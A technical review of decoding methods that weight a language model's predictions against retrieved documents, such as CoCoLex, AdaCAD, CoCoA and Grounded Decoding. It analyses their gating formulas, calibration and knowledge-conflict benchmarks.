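The tests give little indication of how CoCoLex handles misleading evidence, because the researchers supplied documents they knew to be relevant, mostly taken from the reference answers, and searched for passages only within those. On CLERC, they also added distracting passages, but these were less relevant rather than false. Going from three passages to ten lowered agreement with the passages from 74.0 to 66.1 for ordinary decoding, but only from 79.5 to 77.8 for CoCoLex.

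A legal expert also used a five-point scale to rate answers to 25 questions about human rights judgments. Faithfulness averaged 4.24 for ordinary decoding, 3.84 for AdaCAD and 4.44 for CoCoLex. This order only partly matches the automatic scores on that dataset, where AdaCAD and ordinary decoding had almost the same AlignScore. The sample is also small.

CoCoLex took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long per token as ordinary decoding, compared with 1.7 to 1.8 times for CAD. An extended version of CoCoLex copies from the whole document instead of just the retrieved passages. It raised Saul's agreement with the reference on CLERC from 35.0 to 44.9 but made little difference on AQuAECHR. On AQuAECHR, it also took almost three times as long as ordinary decoding.

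### Confidence on both sides

CoCoLex does not use the copy distribution's confidence. ODD, Abu-Shaira and Shi's prefix-tree system for customer conversations, does, setting λ to the tree's confidence divided by the sum of the tree's and the language model's confidence. Before any adjustment, the model's entropy has surprisingly little effect on λ. The model's confidence falls linearly from 1 at zero entropy to 0 at the maximum, which is 10.8 nats for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it is still 0.72 at 3 nats. If the tree's confidence, which is its top probability, is 0.9, raising the model's entropy from 0 to 3 nats moves λ only from 0.47 to 0.55.

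The adjustment for disagreement matters more. ODD multiplies the model's confidence by one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's and the tree's leading tokens. If they have no leading tokens in common, the divergence is 0.69, and the confidence of a completely certain model falls from 1 to 0.31. If the tree's confidence is 0.9, λ is then 0.75. ODD also rescales the model's distribution so that its top probability equals the tree's, so the tree's token usually wins when λ is above one half.

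ODD can therefore correct a confident error, but only because it penalises the model when its predictions differ from the tree's. It never penalises the tree, so a wrong or outdated entry would override the model in the same way.

Abu-Shaira and Shi tested ODD with a fine-tuned GPT-2 of 355 million parameters while changing product names abruptly, incrementally or gradually. Between 3.7% and 9.6% of ODD's answers matched the reference exactly, and none of the baselines' answers did. But the only baselines were greedy decoding and decoding at a different temperature, and neither had access to the new names, so the comparison shows the value of having current text. The paper gives no figures for ODD with a fixed weight. Even in the paper's showcase answer, ODD seems to get the new plan's name wrong, writing "Talk + Net Packet plan" instead of "Talk + Net Pack".

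Tong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HAVE*, use the model's internal activity as the source. Their system estimates how much each token of the supplied text contributes to the next prediction. It multiplies the attention on the token by the size of the information passed on from it, and gives more weight to the attention heads (parallel parts of the network) that seem most sensitive to the text. It then adds the result to the model's distribution:

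score(w) = model(w) + α × (H / log V) × evidence(w)

After rescaling, this is a linear mix with λ = αh / (1 + αh), where h = H / log V. For any α, the weight λ is zero when the entropy is zero. HAVE also restricts the evidence to tokens among the model's leading candidates, so the evidence can't introduce a token that the model gives a very low probability.

Tong and colleagues tested HAVE on five question sets with LLaMA-2 7B and 13B and Mistral-7B. It raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 2.3 points over greedy decoding, but by only 0.4 over DAGCD, an earlier method that also combines attention with entropy. On SearchQA, whose search results are noisy, it did worse than DAGCD with all three models. Its largest gain, 5.9 points, came on NQ-Swap, where copying a false name counts as correct. The researchers removed HAVE's two refinements to attention one at a time,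 but never removed the entropy scaling, so their results don't show whether the gate itself helped.

### How well confidence predicts correctness

All these gates assume that wrong tokens come with high entropy. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested this on short factual questions without documents. They measured confidence at the first token that carries part of the answer:

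confidence = 1 − (entropy of the top 100 tokens) / log 100

Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions from each of two sets. The study reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a confidence measure that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

| Measure of confidence | PopQA | TriviaQA | Mean |
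|---|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Asking the model how sure it is | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

That is good for a signal that needs no extra generation, and it suggests that the rule's first assumption tends to hold. It also means that on TriviaQA a wrong answer ranked above a right one in almost a quarter of comparisons. Gabriel and Wang warn that the measure can't be expected to catch falsehoods that the model gives high probability. They also skipped opening words and looked only at the first token of the answer, while a gate has to act at every token without knowing where the answer starts.

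It is difficult to use entropy to find the token where the model begins the answer itself. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B. On average, entropy peaked at that token, but it was the highest-entropy token in only 20% of individual responses.

There is less evidence for the rule's second assumption, that the source is more reliable than the model when the model is unsure. *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) compared entropy with hallucination in 2,000 answers that a model gave with retrieved text in its prompt. At low entropy, 94% of answers were factually grounded, and at high entropy 72% contained hallucinations. The reported correlation of 0.85 probably describes averages over groups of answers, since it would be unusually high for individual yes-or-no judgements.

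The researchers then read 100 of the high-entropy failures. In 67 of them, the error came from retrieval, with a top passage that was related to the question but factually contradictory. The entropy was a useful warning, but a gate that responded by giving that passage more weight would have made matters worse. CoCoLex and HAVE measure entropy after the model has read the passages, so high entropy can mean that the model lacks knowledge or that the passages are bad. λ should be adjusted to give the passages more weight in the first case and less in the second.

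### Why models guess, and why they sound sure

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains false answers in two stages, the first of which is the initial training that fits a model to the distribution of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it hasn't learned. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that the error rate on such facts is at least about the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this training.

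Later training fails to teach the model to say "I don't know", because most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or abstaining. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, which is better than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this kind of grading. They propose deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence level stated in the instructions. Guessing then raises the average score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and a guess with a 10% chance of being right averages −8 points.

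An entropy gate should work best on guesses of this kind. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, which suggests that the model's probability was spread over many dates. A page with the right date would then need only a small weight to make that date the most likely answer.

The gate also depends on calibration, which means that a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers a calibrated model gives with 90% confidence, nine in ten are correct, so it still makes some confident errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that initial training naturally produces roughly calibrated models, but later training doesn't necessarily preserve this calibration. Fitting the training text well doesn't guarantee truth either, because the model will be confident in misconceptions that are common in the text.

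Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to compare six open models before and after this tuning. It measured calibration by sorting the models' probabilities into ten bands and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

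| Version of the model | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 6.2 |
| After instruction tuning | 19.3 |
| After tuning, with the usual chat format | 22.0 |

Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 points, but it increased overconfidence far more. With the chat format, the gap was 11 points for Llama 3.1 70B but 42 for Gemma 3 4B. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also found overconfidence after tuning, whichever dataset the developers had used. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem partly to developers optimising for accuracy and rarely measuring calibration.

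Overconfidence can change how a gate behaves without changing AUROC. If tuning sharpened every distribution in the same way, right and wrong answers could keep their ranking, and AUROC would stay the same. But CoCoLex's formula uses the absolute entropy, so it would give the source less weight at every token even though the model was no more reliable. A gate designed on one model may therefore need new settings for another, or for the same model after tuning.

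### Several wordings and confident errors

Entropy also rises when a model divides probability among different ways of saying the same thing. In one of Yeom and colleagues' cases, the correct answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "St" 0.115 and "C" (for another of the cathedral's names) 0.131. These add up to 0.49, but greedy decoding chose "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, because it had the highest probability of any single token, 0.312.

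Mixing works well in this case, because if the source gives "Saint" a probability of 1, any λ above 0.06 corrects the answer. But when every leading token is acceptable, there is no error to correct, and the source may steer the sentence towards a passage about something else. Entropy can't distinguish these cases because it depends only on the tokens' probabilities, not their meanings.

As models grow, confident errors become a bigger problem, while probability split among different wordings of the same answer becomes a smaller one. Yeom and colleagues studied errors in which a model gave the possible first tokens of the correct answer a total probability of at least 0.2 but started with a different answer. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, the wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest model to 0.57 in the largest, which has 72 billion parameters. In models without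 instruction tuning, it stayed near 0.3 at every size.

The next table applies CoCoLex's gate to four invented distributions, with no smoothing. The vocabulary is 32,768 tokens, and the source gives one token a probability of 1. In the two middle rows, that token is the right answer.

| Model's probabilities | Entropy | Printed gate | Gate with a floor of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty dates at 0.05 each | 3.00 | λ = 0.25, source's date | λ = 0.25, source's date |
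| Wrong 0.57, right 0.35, other 0.08 | 0.89 | λ = 0.08, wrong | λ = 0.20, right |
| Wrong 0.90, right 0.05, other 0.05 | 0.39 | λ = 0.04, wrong | λ = 0.20, wrong |
| Four good wordings at 0.25 each | 1.39 | λ = 0.12, source's wording | λ = 0.20, source's wording |

In the second row, the answer is correct only because of the floor, which doesn't depend on confidence. In the third, λ would have to exceed 0.46 for the answer to be correct, and the printed gate reaches that value only at an entropy of 6.4 nats. A distribution with 0.90 on one token has an entropy below 1.4 nats, even if the remaining 0.10 is spread over the entire vocabulary.

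Adjusting the formula can't fix this while entropy is its only input. A model that is 90% sure of a wrong date can have the same entropy as one that is 90% sure of the right date, so the gate would give the source the same weight in both cases. A stronger floor would correct more confident errors, but it would also expose more correct answers to bad passages. To respond specifically to the error, the gate has to compare the model's distribution with the source's, as AdaCAD and the related method CoCoA do.

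## Setting the weight by how far the two distributions disagree

The source weight matters mainly where the model and the source disagree, because when their distributions are similar, any weighted average of them is much the same. In the sentence about Napoleon's birth, the model and the source may favour different years but should agree on the grammar, so a gate based on disagreement acts mainly on the year. It can also react to the confident errors that an entropy gate misses.

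Most of these methods run one language model twice, with and without documents in the prompt. Several build on CAD, which extrapolates by the same amount α at every token. They are meant to keep CAD's gains on conflicting passages without its losses on ordinary ones.

### COIECD: switching between two formulas

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, flag individual tokens as conflicting. They start from research suggesting that natural text stays within a narrow band of entropy. If a document fits what the model already knows, they argue, a token's surprise given the document should stay close to the model's entropy without it. For each token they compute

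shift(w) = −log source(w) − H(model)

They apply softmax to the shifts and flag tokens near the top or bottom of the resulting distribution, with a scaling factor of 0.25 setting both bounds. With α = 1, the value they use, an unflagged token keeps its score from ordinary decoding with the document, log source(w), and a flagged token gets CAD's score, 2 log source(w) − log model(w).

However, H(model) is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax, and the flags depend only on the source distribution. Under the lower bound, COIECD flags every token with more than a quarter of the top token's probability, provided there are at least two such tokens. (The upper bound flags only the least probable tokens, which greedy decoding almost never picks.) In the France example, the source gives "Lyon" 0.70 and "Paris" 0.20. Both are above 0.175, a quarter of 0.70, so COIECD flags both. It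 would flag them even if the model gave the same probabilities without the passage. As printed, then, the test detects whether the top token has a close runner-up once the model has read the document, and disagreement between the two distributions affects only the correction.

An ablation on Natural Questions with sampling fits this reading. Removing the lower bound cut accuracy from 46.2% to 44.1%, close to ordinary decoding's 43.8%, while removing the upper bound lowered it by only 0.1 points.

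Yuan and colleagues also split the questions by whether the model already knew the answer. With LLaMA2-13B on Natural Questions, the results were:

| | Model didn't know | Model knew |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding with the passage | 38.5% | 73.1% |
| CAD | 40.5% | 67.5% |
| COIECD | 39.9% | 72.4% |

COIECD kept about two thirds of CAD's gain and avoided most of its loss. But the passages in both columns contained the answer, so the test covers correction and agreement cases but not resistance cases. When the researchers instead used the top passage from a real search system, on questions the model couldn't answer alone, the gain disappeared. Ordinary decoding scored 16.80%, COIECD 16.84% and CAD 16.23%.

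### AdaCAD: strength in proportion to divergence

AdaCAD replaces the switch with a continuous scale. At each token, it sets CAD's α to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two runs' distributions, using base-2 logarithms so that α lies between 0 and 1. In the France example, the divergence is 0.39, which raises the probability of "Lyon" from 0.70 to 0.91. For long text, Wang and colleagues keep α at or above 0.3, because the divergence tends to be low in the generic opening words.

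In the power family, AdaCAD's τ runs from 1 to 2. Even when the two distributions agree, AdaCAD decodes from the run with the document, so it can strengthen the document's influence but can't weaken it. If a false passage has already moved the odds towards a false answer, AdaCAD moves them further.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the scale responds to conflict by running Llama3-70B on two versions of Natural Questions. The passages in NQ-SWAP contain substituted names. In NQ-SYNTH, the passage gives the answer the model had produced without a passage. A response counts as correct if it matches the passage.

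| Method | Substitute name (NQ-SWAP) | Model's own answer (NQ-SYNTH) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| CAD | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| COIECD | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

AdaCAD's highest α in each answer averaged 0.45 on the first set and 0.28 on the second. The second average is well above zero because divergence also rises when a passage only makes the model more confident. Suppose the model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.50 without the passage and 0.99 with it, and the other tokens keep their relative proportions. The divergence is then 0.28, although the model favours the same answer both times.

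Across six question sets and four models, AdaCAD beat ordinary decoding by an average of 2.4 points. Almost all of this came from NQ-SWAP, where the gain was 13 points, while the gain on the other five sets averaged 0.2. On those five sets with Llama3-8B, AdaCAD scored 62.6%, compared with 59.2% for a version of CAD tuned separately for each set and 62.9% for ordinary decoding. On question answering, then, AdaCAD's main benefit is avoiding the accuracy loss that CAD causes.

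AdaCAD's results on summaries are more convincing. On TofuEval, a benchmark of topic-focused dialogue summaries, it raised Llama3-70B's AlignScore from 76.7 to 85.1, compared with 83.9 for CAD. A summary should follow its document, so a method that can only strengthen the document's influence suits the task.

### CoCoA: adding confidence to divergence

Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal (2025), in *CoCoA*, object that the Jensen–Shannon divergence treats meaningful shifts and noise alike, and that it levels off on sharply peaked distributions. (This is Anant Khandelwal, not the Khandelwal of kNN-LM.) Their method uses three quantities:

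- The Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes Kullback–Leibler as a special case. At their setting it is D = −2 log Σ √(model(w) × source(w)), which gives more weight to unlikely tokens.
- The entropy gap, G = H(model) − H(source), which is positive when the document makes the model surer.
- The peakedness m, which is the source distribution's margin.

The first two give a conflict score, s = σ(D + G), and the gate is

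τ = σ(5 log m + log((1 − s) / s))

CoCoA then mixes the two runs geometrically. According to the paper, a high conflict score should push τ towards 1, but the printed formula lowers τ because (1 − s) / s falls as s rises. Suppose the France passage were more persuasive, giving probabilities of 0.97 for "Lyon", 0.02 for "Paris" and 0.01 for "other". Then D = 1.91, G = 0.46 and m = 0.95. The printed formula gives τ = 0.07, and greedy decoding writes "Paris". With the fraction inverted, τ = 0.89 and greedy decoding writes "Lyon".

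The reported results are also hard to reconcile with geometric mixing. With τ between 0 and 1, a token that is less probable than another both with and without the passage is also less probable in the mix. The mix can therefore recover a substitute name that ordinary decoding missed only if the model without the passage gives that name a higher probability than the token chosen with the passage, which should be rare. Yet with Llama3-8B on NQ-SWAP, ordinary decoding scored 47.8%, an even mix 62.5% and full CoCoA 79.2%. The experiments probably used a different formula from the printed one.

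With that caution, CoCoA's scores are the best of this group. In the Llama3-70B test above, it reached 80.8% on substitute names and 86.6% on the model's own answers. On the five question sets other than NQ-SWAP, it beat ordinary decoding by an average of 6.7 points across four models. Removing the divergence lowered Llama3-8B's NQ-SWAP score from 79.2% to 70.8%, and removing the peakedness lowered it to 65.2%, so the source's confidence seems to matter at least as much as the disagreement. In long answers from Llama-3.1-70B, CoCoA raised average faithfulness to the supplied documents from 75.9 to 79.5, while AdaCAD reached 78.3. In all these tests, Khandelwal and colleagues used passages selected as good evidence.

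### CoDe: faithful but natural text

In conversation, following a document closely can produce dull replies. *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives the example of a chat about basketball in which the system recites a record for three-pointers in consecutive playoff games and ignores the user's question. The paper's method, CoDe, draws livelier wording from the run without the document.

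CoDe mixes the runs geometrically, with

τ = δ × C(source) / (C(model) + δ × C(source))

A run's confidence C is the square root of its top probability divided by its entropy. The factor δ = γ × exp(JS) raises the source's share when the runs disagree. With γ = 1 and natural logarithms, δ ranges from 1 to 2, so for two equally confident runs, τ ranges from 0.50 to 0.67. Disagreement therefore adjusts the confidence comparison fairly mildly. In the France example, τ is 0.52 and greedy decoding outputs "Paris".

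A second stage reranks the leading candidates, with a bonus for tokens that resemble words in the document or attend strongly to them. In one case, the model's memory favoured 14 seasons for Michael Jordan's career, but the document gave 15, and reranking selected 15. The table shows results for Llama2-7B-chat on FaithDial, a set of information-seeking conversations. Scores in the last column are higher when a reply uses the document without copying long stretches.

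| Method | Replies judged faithful | Use without copying |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 86.9% | 30.0 |
| CAD | 90.4% | 21.7 |
| CoDe | 90.8% | 29.9 |
| CoDe with equal weights | 89.2% | 32.1 |
| CoDe without reranking | 85.5% | 33.9 |

CoDe matched CAD's faithfulness with much less copying. But without the reranker, the gated mix was less faithful than ordinary decoding. Five annotators compared 200 replies and preferred CoDe to ordinary decoding for naturalness by 1.5 to 1.

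### Grounded Decoding

In *Grounded Decoding*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) changed the second run's input. Both runs receive the retrieved documents and the same answer so far, but the second, evidence-only run does not receive the question. It therefore predicts how a text based on these documents would continue. The two prompts otherwise match exactly, including the system message and the layout of the documents, because a difference in format could be mistaken for a difference in evidence.

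The run with the question, here called "full", takes the model's place in the mix. At τ = 0, the method is thus ordinary retrieval in the prompt, whereas in CoCoA and CoDe τ = 0 means the model without documents. The mix is the distribution that minimises

KL(mix‖full) + ρ × KL(mix‖evidence-only)

where ρ sets the pull of the evidence. Setting the slope to zero for each token, with the constraint that probabilities sum to one, gives

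log mix(w) = (log full(w) + ρ × log evidence-only(w)) / (1 + ρ) − constant

This is a geometric mix with τ = ρ / (1 + ρ). The two runs have equal weight at ρ = 1, and the evidence-only run has an exponent of 0.75 at ρ = 3. Unlike CAD, Grounded Decoding doesn't penalise a token for being likely in one run, but the token needs reasonable support in both.

The gate multiplies three numbers:

ρ = ρ_max × trust × conflict

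The constant ρ_max comes from tuning. Conflict is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the runs divided by its maximum, log 2. Trust depends on the retriever's relevance scores:

trust = σ(γ × (average score − b))

The average gives more weight to the best passages. Because b is the median top score on validation questions, trust is 0.5 when a question's average score equals that median. The system computes trust once per question and conflict at every token.

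In the researchers' trace of a sentence from a biography, τ stays between 0.06 and 0.14 on "The", "was", "born" and "in", but reaches 0.56 on "novelist", 0.64 on "Trieste" and 0.66 on "1947". A token-level gate should behave much like this, but the trace doesn't show which run was right about 1947.

The main tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and passages retrieved from Wikipedia. ALCE evaluates long answers with citations. Its citation score is based on both how many citations support their statements and how many statements have adequate citations.

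| Method | Natural Questions, exact match | ALCE citation score | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval in the prompt | 41.2 | 47.5 | 71.2 |
| CAD | 42.1 | 49.8 | 74.5 |
| AdaCAD | 44.3 | 52.7 | 78.1 |
| COIECD | 44.8 | 53.4 | 78.9 |
| CoCoA | 45.1 | 54.1 | 79.5 |
| Grounded Decoding, fixed ρ | 45.8 | 55.8 | 81.2 |
| Grounded Decoding, gated | 47.6 | 58.6 | 84.5 |

The average biography went from 24.5 claims to 23.4, so making fewer claims explains little of the FActScore gain. The scores and claim counts together imply that unsupported claims per biography fell from about seven to just under four.

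When components were changed one at a time, a fixed ρ gave 10.0 of the 13.3 points gained on FActScore, and the gate added the other 3.3. Gating by conflict alone scored 82.1, and gating by trust alone scored 81.8. Replacing the evidence-only run with one given the question but no documents lowered the score to 76.5.

Linear mixing of the same two runs scored 82.5 on FActScore and 56.8 on citations, against 84.5 and 58.6 for geometric mixing. Shihab and colleagues attribute the difference to tokens that only one run favours, which remain plausible candidates under linear mixing. They consider linear mixing a reasonable substitute because the gap is small. Here, what the second run read mattered more than the formula that combined the runs.

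Both runs receive the documents, so their divergence mostly reflects the effect of the question, which makes it an odd measure of conflict between memory and evidence. At the start of an answer to "When did the bridge open?", nothing in particular prompts the evidence-only run to produce a date. The runs then diverge, and the gate gives more weight to the run without the question. The gain on Natural Questions suggests that this did no net harm, but the researchers acknowledge that the evidence-only run can become ambiguous when the documents describe several people or places. FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia, which supplied the passages. The second run doubles the time per token, from 12.5 to 25 milliseconds.

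### A theory of benefit and detriment

Retrieved text can supply missing knowledge or mislead the model. In *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) try to predict which effect is larger at each token, without labels for whether the text is useful.

They describe a language model as inferring a hidden "concept" from its input and predicting the next token from that concept. With documents in the prompt, the prediction has two parts. One comes from the retrieved concept z*, which the model infers from the documents, and the other from all the concepts z that it learned in training. The influence of a learned concept, relative to the retrieved one, depends on exp(v), where

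v ≈ −(benefit − detriment)

benefit = KL(retrieved text‖model's prediction under z)

detriment = KL(retrieved text‖model's prediction under z*)

The benefit is large when the text differs from what the model would predict from its own knowledge. The detriment is large when the model's prediction still differs from the text after the model has inferred the text's concept. If the benefit is 2.0 and the detriment is 0.5, exp(v) is 0.22 and the documents dominate. If the values are reversed, exp(v) is 4.5 and the model's own knowledge dominates.

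The approximation assumes that every token has at least some minimum probability under the retrieved concept, and that the probability of moving to a separator between passages stays within fixed bounds, which lets the derivation treat the passages as roughly independent.

Xu and colleagues avoid the need for labels by making two further assumptions about what the terms mean. First, they reason that if the retrieved text were perfect, its distribution would match the truth, so its distance from the model's own prediction would measure what the model lacks. Second, they interpret the remaining gap under z* as the model's resistance to the text, and treat strong resistance as a sign that the text may be misleading, in place of a direct judgement about whether it is right.

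They then replace the two terms, which a decoder can't compute, with two distances. D is the total absolute difference between the model's prediction with the documents and the documents' distribution. M is the same difference between the model's prediction with the documents and its prediction without them. The benefit is larger than the detriment when D < M, that is, when the prediction with the documents is closer to the documents' distribution than to the prediction without them.

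The proof has a gap. It relies on the lower bound on D falling whenever benefit minus detriment rises, which is justified by varying one term at a time. With the constants set to one, that bound is exp(detriment − benefit) − √(2 × detriment). If the benefit stays at 2 and the detriment falls from 0.5 to 0.1, benefit minus detriment rises from 1.5 to 1.9, but the bound also rises, from −0.78 to −0.30. The test is therefore better treated as a heuristic than as a theorem.

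The test also fails on the France example. Suppose the passage's own distribution puts all its probability on "Lyon". The prediction with the passage gives "Lyon" 0.70, so D = 0.60 and M = 1.30, and the test counts the passage as beneficial. The test measures whether the passage swayed the model's prediction, so a false passage can pass if it is persuasive.

Resistance does carry some information, though. Tok-RAG, the method built on it, runs the model with and without documents, and where the two runs choose different tokens, it applies a version of the test based on word meanings. Xu and colleagues checked this test on tokens where exactly one run had predicted the actual next word. For LLaMA-2-7B, the test's AUROC was 0.82 on Wikipedia text, 0.71 on Natural Questions and 0.64 on biographies. Choosing the run with the higher top probability gave 0.73, 0.67 and 0.62. On TriviaQA, when every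 retrieved passage ranked highly in the search but was irrelevant, Tok-RAG raised accuracy from 43.8% to 53.5%. This result is better evidence about how the method handles irrelevant text than about how it handles false text.

### Why divergence can't settle who is right

All these gates measure how far the runs differ, but not which run is right. AdaCAD, CoDe and Grounded Decoding give the documents more weight as the difference grows, which assumes that the documents are usually right when the runs disagree. The divergence could be identical whether the documents are right in nine out of ten such cases or in four out of ten. Following them would correct nine answers for each one it spoils in the first case, but spoil six for every four it corrects in the second.

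Most of the tests can't expose this problem, because they supply passages that contain the answer or count agreement with the passage as success. The search experiment by Yuan and colleagues is an exception, and COIECD's advantage almost vanished in it. They regard noisy documents as a separate problem for retrievers and rerankers. Wang and colleagues defend following the context by arguing that even improved models will have gaps in their knowledge, such as events after their training ended. That is a good reason to trust a recent, reliable document, but the divergence doesn't show whether a document is recent or reliable.

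CoCoA requires a confident source, which may filter out vague passages. But a clearly written false statement can also produce a very confident source, as in the version of the France example with "Lyon" at 0.97. Grounded Decoding adds retriever trust, but Shihab and colleagues say this signal "does not aim to verify factual correctness". They warn that the method may faithfully reproduce wrong documents, and they recommend filtering the documents and checking their sources separately.

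### What agreement is worth

Agreement between the runs is evidence that a token is right only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose each run answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so an answer they agree on is right 94% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that figure falls to 86%. If they always make the same errors, it is 80%, the same as for one run alone.

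Running one model twice puts a system towards the weaker end of this range. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their two runs typically make correlated errors and that their gains can't come from combining independent predictions. The runs share the documents as well as the model, so if every retrieved page repeats the same false date, both runs are likely to favour it, the divergence will be close to zero, and the gate won't correct the error. A separate source, such as corpus counts, has the same weakness if it draws on the model's training text.

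NQ-SYNTH contains an extreme case of false agreement. When asked who wrote the children's book *We're Going on a Bear Hunt*, Llama3-70B answered Brian Urlacher instead of Michael Rosen. The dataset's construction process then inserted Urlacher's name into the passage. The model and the passage now agree on the wrong answer, which the benchmark counts as correct, so a gate that relies on agreement has no basis for intervening.

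## Choosing which side to trust when they conflict

AdaCAD can only strengthen a document's influence, but two methods from 2026 can also favor the model's own knowledge. To test them, researchers need to know how each model answers without a document.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Jiang and colleagues built TriState-Bench for this purpose in June 2026. It contains 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. Each fact comes with three wordings of a question, a passage that gives the right answer, and a passage with a wrong answer of the same type swapped in. The model under test first answers all three wordings without a passage. It counts as knowing the fact if it reliably gets all three right, and as not knowing it if it gets all three wrong. The researchers discard the facts in between and sort the rest into three cases, with 400 questions each:

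| Case | Model alone | Passage | What the decoder should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Wrong | Right | Follow the passage |
| Resistance | Right | Wrong | Keep the model's answer |
| Agreement | Right | Right | Leave the answer as it is |

One resistance case uses a passage with the false claim that John Adams was the first president of the United States, from 1789 to 1797. The labels depend on the model, so the same fact can produce a correction case for one model and a resistance case for another. The benchmark leaves out questions where the model and the passage are both wrong.

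### Letting the more confident side decide

The method that Jiang and colleagues propose, Adaptive Regime Routing, runs the model with and without the passage and combines the two distributions in the power family. At each token, it sets the exponent in two steps:

direction = +1 if the source's top probability is higher than the model's, otherwise −1

τ = 1 + direction × JS / log 2

The direction determines which side to favour, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, determines how strongly. If the source is more confident, τ is between 1 and 2, as in AdaCAD. Otherwise, it is between 0 and 1.

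In the France example, the model gives "Paris" 0.80 and the source gives "Lyon" 0.70, so the direction is −1. The scaled divergence is 0.39 and τ is 0.61. Greedy decoding switches to "Lyon" only when τ passes 0.69, so it still outputs "Paris". The more persuasive passage raises "Lyon" to 0.97. The direction then becomes +1, τ rises to 1.76, and the method reinforces the false answer.

The exponent τ can jump when the model's and the source's top probabilities are close. If the scaled divergence is 0.8, a tiny rise in the source's confidence can move τ from 0.2 to 1.8. In mild conflicts, the choice of side hardly matters because τ stays close to 1. Suppose the model gives "Paris" 0.55 and "Lyon" 0.45, while the source gives "Paris" 0.46 and "Lyon" 0.54. The rule favors the model, but the divergence is so small that τ is 0.99 and greedy decoding still selects "Lyon".

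### What routing gains and costs

The table gives exact-match scores for Llama3-8B, the model on which routing did best in resistance cases.

| Method | Correction | Resistance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the passage | 2.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% |
| Ordinary decoding with the passage | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| CAD (α = 1) | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| COIECD | 30.3% | 1.8% | 35.0% |
| AdaCAD | 51.5% | 3.3% | 48.5% |
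| Fixed τ of 0.5 | 40.8% | 42.5% | 89.3% |
| Fixed τ of 0.75 | 70.5% | 17.8% | 81.8% |
| Adaptive Regime Routing | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |

Routing beats a fixed exponent on the trade-off between correction and resistance. Judging from the two fixed settings, an exponent that matched routing's 33% on resistance would score only about 52% on correction. But routing still loses most of the answers the model got right without the passage. On the four models without instruction tuning, it recovered between a sixth and a third of the resistance answers lost when the passage was added.

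The average over the three cases doesn't reliably show whether a method is useful. The model already knows the answer in two of them, so Llama3-8B scores almost as well when it ignores every passage (61.5%) as it does with routing (61.7%). On Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, however, routing beat ignoring the passage by 14 to 16 points.

Exact match also depends on how brief an answer is, not only on whether it is correct. Llama3-8B's exact match score on agreement cases fell from 91% to 65% when it received a correct passage, and the model tends to copy whole sentences instead of stopping after the answer. Some of the gain from routing probably comes from shorter answers.

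The prompt also affects the resistance scores. It told the model to answer "using only the references listed below", so a model that answered "John Adams" was following instructions. Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests that a prompt that allowed prior knowledge would have reduced the copying without any change to decoding.

Jiang and colleagues compared four signals for choosing the direction:

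- Whether the two top tokens differ did little better than chance, since they usually differ in both correction and resistance cases.
- Whether the divergence exceeds 0.5 did somewhat better.
- Whether the passage lowers the entropy did clearly better than either.
- Whether the passage raises the top probability, the signal they adopted, also did clearly better.

This supports comparing the confidence of the two sides, although the comparison is probably easier on this benchmark than in practice. The benchmark keeps only facts on which the model answers consistently across wordings and repeated samples, so the model is probably more confident in its right answers in resistance cases than in its right answers in general.

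The researchers also conclude that the direction matters more than the strength, because routing with a constant strength of 0.5 beat AdaCAD on Qwen2.5-7B. However, the constant version gained only about one point over ordinary decoding across the three cases, while the divergence-based version gained more than four.

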